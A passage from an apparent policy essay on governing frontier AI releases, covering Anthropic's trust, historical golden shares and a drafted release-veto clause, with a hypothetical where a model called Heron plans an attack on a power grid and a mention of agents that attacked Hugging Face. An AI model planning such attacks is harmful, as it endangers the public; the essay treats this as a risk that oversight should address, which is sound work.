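If all four voted for the halt, public shareholders could not remove them, and the founders could not do so by an ordinary vote, because those seats belong to the trust. A lawsuit would probably fail for the same reasons as at OpenAI, but Anthropic's directors would have to show that they had weighed shareholders' financial interests, because they have no mission-only clause to rely on.

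The financial pressure would be harder to resist. Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, although delaying one model would put only part of that at risk. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, come to about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has planned for enormous growth. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares have no general vote, but executives who need that money have a strong reason to avoid a long halt.

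The trust's majority could also push for a less cautious decision. If Dario Amodei wanted to hold Heron back and the trust's four directors thought he was too cautious, they could order the launch. The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes would not help him, because shareholders do not decide on releases. He could delay the launch by reporting that the safeguards were not ready, but the four directors could then replace him.

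### Who can change the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to increase as the trust gained power. Anthropic wanted the arrangement to survive an attack while the stakes were high, but also wanted a way to change it if the experiment went wrong.

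Reports from before the listing often put the threshold for overriding the trust at 85 percent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter in which this was one of two ways to do so. The other required separate majorities of different classes, including 75 percent of most of the voting preferred stock. By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found that other shareholders could no longer use it to override the trust, because converting the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the trust's consent. From this, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement.

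The old figure should not be applied to the listed company because it dates from a time when investors held preferred shares and the founders' special share did not exist. The founders could also reach the same percentage more easily now. If changing the trust took 85 percent of general votes today, they would start with 50.1 percent and need another 34.9 points, which is about 70 percent of the Class A votes. Before the listing, they would have needed the support of investors holding a much larger share of the total.

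Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, which implies that the founders' 50.1 percent is not enough by itself. The employees would presumably act through their Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters that Popular AI describes as specified protections. Frazier thinks any change would be very hard because several groups would have to agree, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the trustees need not be one of those groups.

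Outside investors cannot abolish the trust by a general vote while the Class F share exists, because all the Class A shares together fall short of a majority. The danger to the trustees comes from inside the company. If the trustees' directors halted Heron and the founders called the decision a disastrous mistake, the founders could ask employees to vote for a weaker trust. Employees might agree because they trust the founders, or because the delay had reduced the value of their own shares.

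How well the employees' vote protects the trust depends on how large a majority the founders need. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff turned against its board in 2023, and even a very high threshold might not have helped there. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many joined because of its reputation for safety, and they would be voting on a permanent change to the trust rather than on whether to reinstate a popular chief executive. However, employees who leave to join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so those who resign in protest and join another AI company would leave the vote to more contented colleagues.

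### Trustees with nothing to gain

The best argument for the trust is that its members do not profit from a model launch. When Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the economist Ben Bernanke had become a trustee, it emphasised that trustees hold no equity in the company. The Class T share also pays nothing. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, the trustees can elect cautious directors without financial loss to themselves or their institution.

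The directors, who vote on a release, do not necessarily share this independence. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares, which gives them an interest in the share price. Its trustees can choose directors wealthy enough not to care about the share price, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but they cannot vote in the directors' place.

Supporters of the trust can also argue that a majority of the board is more useful than a veto over releases. Directors have a legal right to see the company's records, a right that trustees do not have as trustees. Directors also approve budgets, can order better security, and can dismiss the chief executive. A veto would let the trustees block Heron, but they would still depend on executives who might be just as careless with the next model.

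The power to dismiss the chief executive is weaker than it looks, though. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, he had no special votes to use against it. If the trust's directors fired Dario Amodei, the other founders could still control the Class F share, elect three of the seven directors and campaign among the staff for a change to the trust. Knowing this, the directors might reasonably allow a doubtful release and keep this power for a worse one.

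Critics also question whether the trustees know enough about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. In 2023 Anthropic listed AI safety first among the fields the trustees would come from, and Christiano clearly came from that field. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who also advises the US government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

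The trustees are a distinguished group, and they don't need a machine learning researcher's skills to judge directors. Bernanke, who led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, has more experience than most AI researchers of making urgent decisions with poor information. But if executives and testers disagree about whether Heron's filters work, the trustees will need outside experts to tell them who is right. Their right to approve the reviewers of risk reports helps if a review can finish before the launch.

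Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence. Only Shah remains from that first group, and later trustees were chosen by other trustees, so the doubt is less serious now. But people who choose their own successors tend to choose people like themselves, so a trust that began on friendly terms with the founders may stay that way.

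The trustees have one public outlet, the commentary that closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which Daniela Amodei promises will be the first in an annual series. Trustees who lost an argument over a release could use that space to tell shareholders, staff and governments that they had objected. The objection might appear months after the launch, but executives who expected it would have a reason to settle the disagreement beforehand.

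## Golden shares and how a release veto could be written

Anthropic's trustees can object to a launch but cannot block it. A golden share could give them the power to block one. This is a share, often a single one, that lets its holder veto specified decisions whatever the other shareholders want.

Fernhill's mission share differs from a golden share because its main purpose is to elect directors. The holder of a golden share can only veto decisions. It could not dismiss a careless chief executive or order another test of Heron unless the share's terms also granted those powers, but it could stop a launch without first persuading four directors who owe duties to the company. OpenAI's Class N stock carries both the power to elect directors and a veto, though the veto does not cover releases.

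Writers on AI policy often use "golden share" more loosely. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* and American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* both apply it to ordinary government shareholdings. A government that owned 5 percent of a company's ordinary shares would have about 5 percent of the votes and no veto.

### Britain's special shares and the European court

British governments made golden shares common in the 1980s, when they sold state-owned companies. Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, counts 51 golden shares, 20 of which remained. A typical golden share stopped anyone from holding more than 15 percent of a company's shares, and shareholders could not remove that limit without the government's written consent. According to Hansard (1996), some also covered the sale of important assets or the nationality of the chief executive, but none let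 the government interfere in the company's day-to-day business.

The government gave up its veto over the carmaker Jaguar when bidders appeared. In October 1989, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament that he would let shareholders lift the 15 percent limit more than a year before it was due to expire. An opposition member asked what the point of a golden share was if ministers gave it up as soon as it might be useful. Ridley answered that speculation about his intentions was harming the company, and that the share had never given a government control over Jaguar's plants, research or new models (Hansard, 1989). Ford bought Jaguar soon afterwards.

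Ridley may have been right, since Jaguar needed more capital than it could raise alone. But in December he also admitted that he disliked special shares because they could force him into a choice that "could be said to be partial" (Hansard, 1989). Anyone who holds a veto over AI models will have to make such choices several times a year.

Other golden shares failed in court. The European Union's treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and the European Commission argued that golden shares discouraged foreign investors. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because investors could not tell from the rules when the minister would refuse consent. In *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), the court announced that it had also rejected Spain's system and Britain's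 share in the airport operator BAA. Britain had argued that BAA's rules were a matter of private company law and had not tried to justify them on public-interest grounds.

Britain then changed BAA's rules, and the Commission closed the case in October 2004, according to European Sources Online. The Spanish group Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006. The government kept a veto over sales of British Energy's nuclear power stations but limited it to national security grounds (Hansard, 2004).

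In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies, which are the best model for a release veto. The companies had to notify the energy minister before they sold or repurposed important pipelines, and the minister had 21 days to object. Two government representatives also sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a board decision conflicted with energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. That request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.

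The court approved Belgium's golden shares because the companies did not need permission in advance, the minister faced strict deadlines and had to give reasons, and judges could review the result. The treaty rules it applied are aimed at governments, so they are unlikely to affect a foundation's veto over a Delaware company. But the court's tests would be sensible for any veto, because a company that knows the grounds and the deadline can plan around them. Belgium had not used its rights by 1998, so the case shows only that the design was lawful.

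### The Reuters Founders Share

When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave one Founders Share to a company run by trustees. Their job was to protect principles, adopted in 1941, that commit Reuters to independence and freedom from bias. No shareholder was supposed to own more than 15 percent. If somebody tried to take control of 30 percent or more of the votes, the trustees could use the Founders Share to outvote everyone else.

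The largest test came in 2007, when the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family would own about 53 percent of the combined company, far above the limit. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they approved it after Thomson agreed to apply the Reuters principles to the whole business and to keep the Founders Share, which still exists. The trustees had used their share to bargain for assurances, which Ridley had told Parliament he could not properly do with Jaguar's golden share.

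The Founders Share lets the trustees protect Reuters's ownership but leaves each decision about publication to editors, because Reuters publishes far too many stories for the trustees to review. A veto over a model's release would be closer to giving the trustees a say in which stories run on the front page.

### The US government's share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025, the Trump administration allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in return for a golden share. Cravath, a law firm, describes it as a single Class G share that cannot be sold and pays nothing. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* explains that the charter forbids certain acts without Donald Trump's written consent. These acts include moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, transferring jobs abroad and closing plants, and the commerce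 secretary said they also include cutting or delaying $14 billion of planned investment (Spotlight PA (2025)).

The golden share's power belongs to Trump personally while he is president. PublicSource reports that under any other president it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In a letter of 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share and designated an under secretary of commerce to act on the agreement.

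The administration used the share within months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there. R Street reports that the administration invoked the share to keep the unprofitable plant open. U.S. Steel dropped the plan the same month.

The episode is good evidence that a golden share can work quickly when its holder is willing to use it. But Trump had other ways to hurt U.S. Steel, such as tariffs and regulation, so a foundation with an identical share would have had less influence. Keeping the plant open was also popular, whereas a foundation that held back a model would more often be asking people to accept a loss.

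### Novo Nordisk: a foundation that replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation does not need a golden share to control the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital firm Variant, says the Foundation holds about 77 percent of the votes but only 28 percent of the equity, in shares it cannot sell.

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs, and the Foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the directors would accept. On 21 October, the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. They did not fight a shareholder vote that they were certain to lose. On 14 November, shareholders elected replacements, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation, became the company's chair too.

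A golden share could not have changed the board, because a veto does not give its holder the power to appoint directors. But the change took 24 days, which would be too slow to stop a launch planned for two weeks' time. Voting control is also just as useful to a foundation that wants faster launches. The Foundation itself intervened because it thought the company was reacting too slowly to a competitor.

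### What counts as a release

Most golden shares cover sales, relocations and changes of control. These events are rare, and they are easy to define because they involve a buyer, a contract and a completion date. If a company issues shares in breach of its charter, a court can often cancel them. Model releases are more frequent. OpenAI released three major models in just over four months of 2025, and a court could not have undone what users had already learned from them.

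A release can also happen in small steps. A company might offer a model to ten customers, then a thousand, then give it a web browser and finally remove some of its filters. If the veto covers only "public launches", executives can do most of this without asking the board. The table gives one reasonable way to define which steps the veto covers.

| Act | Needs clearance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the public | Yes | Anyone could misuse the model |
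| A preview for selected customers | Yes | They could misuse it too, and Microsoft offered GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal review |
| Publishing the weights | Yes, separately | Nobody can recall them |
| Giving a released model new tools or weaker filters | Yes, if tests show a new danger | An old model can become more dangerous |
| Fixing a bug or strengthening filters | No, but notify the holder | A delay could leave users less safe |
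| Testing in a sealed environment | No | The holder needs the results |
| Internal use with access to outside systems | Yes | An unreleased model can still attack somebody |

The last row is the most controversial, because developers use unreleased models every day to write code and run experiments. But a veto that began at the public launch would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To avoid holding up daily work, the holder could approve each type of internal access once rather than every task.

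The clause also has to identify which models it covers. Variant recommends a veto that applies once a model crosses a defined risk threshold, so that a judge can easily tell whether the company has broken the rule, but the testers may have chosen the wrong threshold. A better approach is to use a simple measure, such as the computing power used in training, to decide which models need clearance, and then let the holder refuse on broader grounds. Belgium's minister could object to anything that harmed the national interest in energy, and the court accepted this because the procedure was strict.

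### Silence, deadlines and evidence

Suppose Fernhill asks for clearance 40 times a year, and the holder misses the deadline twice. Treating silence as a refusal would delay two launches only because the holder was late, while treating it as consent would let two models be released without a review. If one model in 40 is dangerous enough to refuse, the second rule would let a dangerous model be released about once every 20 years.

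If silence counts as consent, executives could send their most doubtful requests just before a holiday. The European court preferred Belgium's system partly because silence allowed the company to proceed, but that case concerned pipelines, which a government can usually recover. If nobody can recall a model after its release, silence should block the release. The holder of the golden share then needs a deadline, and a substitute who decides if the holder misses it. Otherwise the holder could kill a product by ignoring the request.

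Belgium's system also required a company to notify the minister before selling a pipeline, but the notice did not suspend the sale, as the Belgian government pointed out. A release clause should forbid the launch until the veto holder has answered.

A 21-day deadline might suit a pipeline, but it would take up most of the 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Ten days is more realistic if the holder has followed the model during training. The period should start only when the company has supplied all its test results, including unfavourable drafts and failed tests. Otherwise executives could use up most of the ten days looking for missing files.

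The company must not be able to cut the budget for the holder's own technical staff after a refusal. If Fernhill's charter gave the holder 0.1 percent of revenue and annual revenue were $10 billion, the holder would have $10 million a year, enough for about 20 specialists at $500,000 each. These specialists should be able to read the testing records directly and talk to testers in confidence. Belgium's non-voting representatives similarly gave the holder direct access to information, since they could hear about a decision in the boardroom instead of waiting for a letter.

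### Who can lift a halt or change the veto

The veto is only advisory if Fernhill's board can lift a halt, but if only the holder can lift it, the company has no remedy against a holder that is lazy or unreasonable. One solution is to let the company ask for a new decision whenever it has new evidence, and to let a court check that the holder gave honest reasons connected to safety. The court should not decide whether Heron is safe, because that would take months and judges know less about it than the testers.

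The company also must not be able to remove the people who hold the veto. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it promised an independent board the power to protect the brand's social mission. According to Variant, the arrangement lasted 25 years, until Unilever moved the business into a new company, Magnum. In late 2025, Magnum decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them, even though they still had a strong veto on paper. The dispute is now in court. A release clause should therefore give the holder's own trustees control of appointments and removals, and allow a court or attorney general to remove a trustee for misconduct.

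If the veto were only an ordinary board policy, the board could repeal it at any time. Variant recommends putting the veto in the charter and attaching it to a separate class of shares, so that the holder of those shares could block any change to it. Most listed public benefit corporations in the United States protect their missions less strongly. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 of them, which found that only four required more than an ordinary majority to weaken the mission.

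Even a charter provision can leave gaps. The advertising technology company The Trade Desk needed a two-thirds vote to amend its charter, but in 2024 the Court of Chancery let it move to Nevada by a simple majority because the rule did not mention moving to another state. A release veto should therefore expressly cover mergers, moves to another state and transfers of models to affiliated companies. Otherwise, Fernhill could transfer Heron to a new subsidiary that had never agreed to the veto.

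### What a court can order quickly

Delaware's Court of Chancery can issue a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the judge can hear more evidence. The applicant must show a plausible claim, a threat of harm that money could not repair, and that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. In an emergency, a judge may decide within a day or two. A trial takes much longer, even on an unusually fast schedule. When Twitter sued Musk on 12 July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court set the trial for 17 October, 97 days later.

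The clause should therefore rest on a question the judge can decide at the first hearing. A judge can determine within minutes whether the holder cleared the model in writing, but might need five expert witnesses to decide whether the model is dangerous. The company should also agree in the clause that an uncleared release would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges often accept such a statement, though they don't have to.

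A court order can't retrieve weights once they are published, so a technical lock would be more reliable than a lawsuit. Fernhill could store its weights so that copying them out or giving customers access to them requires two digital keys, one of which belongs to the golden share's holder. An accidental release would then be unlikely, and although a determined executive could still get around the lock, doing so would probably take help from several engineers.

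### A sample clause and an urgent case

Fernhill's charter might attach the following clause to a single veto share. A real version would need many more definitions.

> 1. The Company may not Release a Covered Model without the Holder's written clearance.
> 2. "Release" means giving anyone outside the Company access to a model or its weights, or letting the model act on outside systems. It excludes testing that the Holder has approved.
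> 3. The Holder must clear, restrict or refuse a Release within ten days of receiving a request with all test results. If it does not answer, the Reserve Reviewer must decide within three more days, and silence from either does not count as clearance.
> 4. A refusal must give reasons based on a risk of serious harm to the public. The Company may ask again when it has new evidence, or after 60 days.
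> 5. Only the Holder may lift a refusal, unless a court finds that the Holder acted in bad faith or outside this clause.
> 6. No amendment, merger, conversion or transfer may weaken this clause without the Holder's written consent.
> 7. A Release without clearance would cause irreparable harm, and the Holder may ask a court to stop it immediately.

Heron's testers report on Monday 1 March, and the chief executive still wants to launch on the 15th. She requests clearance on Wednesday but leaves out the test in which Heron planned an attack on a power grid, saying her staff are still reviewing it. The holder's specialists have already seen the test in the company's records. They ask for the full report and get it on Friday 5 March, so the ten days end on the 15th.

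The specialists try the new filters themselves. In 3 of 40 attempts, Heron still produces a plan an amateur could use. On Friday 12 March, the holder refuses clearance and explains why in two pages.

The chief executive has already promised Heron to customers. She decides that a "private preview" for 200 companies is not a launch and schedules it for Monday. An engineer warns the holder on Saturday, and the holder's lawyers go to court that evening. At a telephone hearing on Sunday, the judge confirms that the 200 companies are outside Fernhill and that the holder has not given clearance, and orders Fernhill to wait.

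A week later, electricity companies ask to use Heron to find their own weak points. The holder clears it for 12 named companies, on computers that Fernhill monitors. On 20 April Fernhill submits better filters, and the specialists fail to get a usable plan in 400 attempts. The holder clears the model for public release on 26 April, so the launch is 42 days late.

The clause works here because an engineer spoke up and the launch was still two days away. If the chief executive had opened the preview on Friday night, the holder could only have asked the court to shut it down. If she had published the weights, the holder would have had a strong case for a lawsuit but no other remedy, unless Fernhill had installed the two-key lock.

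### What people have proposed for AI companies

Variant's essay comes closest to proposing such a clause. Variant recommends that mission-driven founders give an outside body the right to block specific acts, including a release that crosses a risk threshold, and not settle for a right to be consulted. Because early investors may resist, Variant suggests that founders write the veto into the company's documents at the start but let it take effect later, perhaps when the company goes public or its models reach a certain level of ability. The delay is risky for a release veto because executives would have a reason to argue that a model had not reached that level.

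Fan and Nguyen instead propose changing the law to require AI start-ups to set up a board safety committee, so that they wouldn't need unusual ownership structures. The requirement would cover even companies whose founders don't want to give up power. But the committee would be made up of the company's own directors, so it would answer to whoever elects the board, which at Meta or Alphabet means the founders.

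Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* asks OpenAI to define in its charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit humanity. A definition would make it easier to judge a dispute over the board's refusal to release a model, though it would not stop a launch by itself.

Governments have mostly discussed owning shares. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to take 50 percent of every "systemically important" AI company for a public fund, and a reported offer by Altman to give the government a stake in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) puts that stake at 5 percent and notes that the government would then have its own interest in whether to limit a release. Even a government with half the votes would have no release veto and would need to act through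 the directors it chose.

A law could create a release veto without golden shares. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. OpenAI's proposal includes an evaluator that cannot block deployment.

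### Objections to a release veto

The holder of a golden share might come to have the same interests as the company. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public ownership makes this more likely, and cites Norway, whose dependence on the oil companies it invests in has held back its climate policy. A veto share that pays nothing, like the one in U.S. Steel, avoids this problem.

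But money did not persuade Ridley or the Reuters trustees to give way. Each faced an attractive offer and a reasonable argument that refusing would hurt the company they were supposed to protect. Executives at a frontier developer would have similar arguments for a launch. The clause could require the holder to publish its reasons for clearing a doubtful model as well as for refusing one. It could also limit trustees to a single long term, so they need not please anyone to be reappointed. An attorney general could still step in if the trustees failed badly. When the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company in 2002, no shareholder could stop it, but Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale.

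A veto could also lead to deadlock if the holder refuses every model, or if the company and the holder argue for months while customers leave. Deadlines, a reserve reviewer and partial clearance reduce this risk, as they did for Heron, but they cannot remove it. A real veto must let the holder stop the company from selling a model that the holder sincerely believes is too dangerous at any level of safeguards.

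Investors might also pay less for shares in a company if someone else can stop it from selling its product. Variant concedes that every control of this kind makes fundraising harder, though it says investors accept a veto over a short list of acts more readily than an open-ended one. It also cites research showing that companies controlled by foundations are about as profitable as similar companies and survive longer. But most of those companies are mature and fund themselves, while a frontier developer has to keep raising money.

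BAA's share price gives a rough indication of how much a veto costs shareholders. The shares rose by less than 2 percent when the European court ruled against the golden share, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. If the veto had seriously reduced the company's value, they would probably have risen more, though investors may have expected the ruling. OpenAI provides better evidence, since it raised $122 billion in March 2026, five months after it agreed to give its safety committee an approval right over releases. Investors may have assumed that the committee would never use that right against a major product, so the first long halt could still make the next funding round more expensive.

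Rivals could also release an equally dangerous model while Fernhill waits. In the earlier example, launching Heron without a fix left shareholders $4 billion better off on average and cost outsiders $10 billion. If there is a 30 percent chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway, a halt prevents only $7 billion of expected damage, still more than the $4 billion it costs shareholders. The halt stops being worthwhile once that chance passes 60 percent. The holder should therefore consider how close competitors are to release, but the argument that a rival will do it anyway is weak unless one is nearly ready. A company's veto cannot protect the public from other companies, which is the best reason to prefer a law that covers all of them.

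The last objection applies to governments. R Street fears that a president with a stake in an AI company would use it to influence what models output and when companies release them. Much of its evidence concerns ordinary shareholdings. In 2015, for example, France spent about $1.3 billion on extra shares in the carmaker Renault to win a vote on the state's own voting rights. A well-drafted golden share would have made that purchase unnecessary. But the Granite City case supports R Street's argument, because the administration used a share it had justified on national security grounds to save jobs at an unprofitable plant.

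Supporters of public ownership reply that critics overlook its civic benefits (for example, Wilkins and Tucker, 2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*). Voters can at least remove a government, unlike a foundation that picks its own trustees. The narrower British Energy veto also suggests a compromise in which a government may refuse consent only on stated security grounds, must give its reasons, and can be overruled in court.

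The government can also influence release decisions without owning shares. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government now owns stakes, but it held no stake in OpenAI when the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned Altman not to release the model without approval. The request lacked published criteria, a deadline and any obvious way for OpenAI to appeal, all of which the European court would have expected of a golden share in a gas company.
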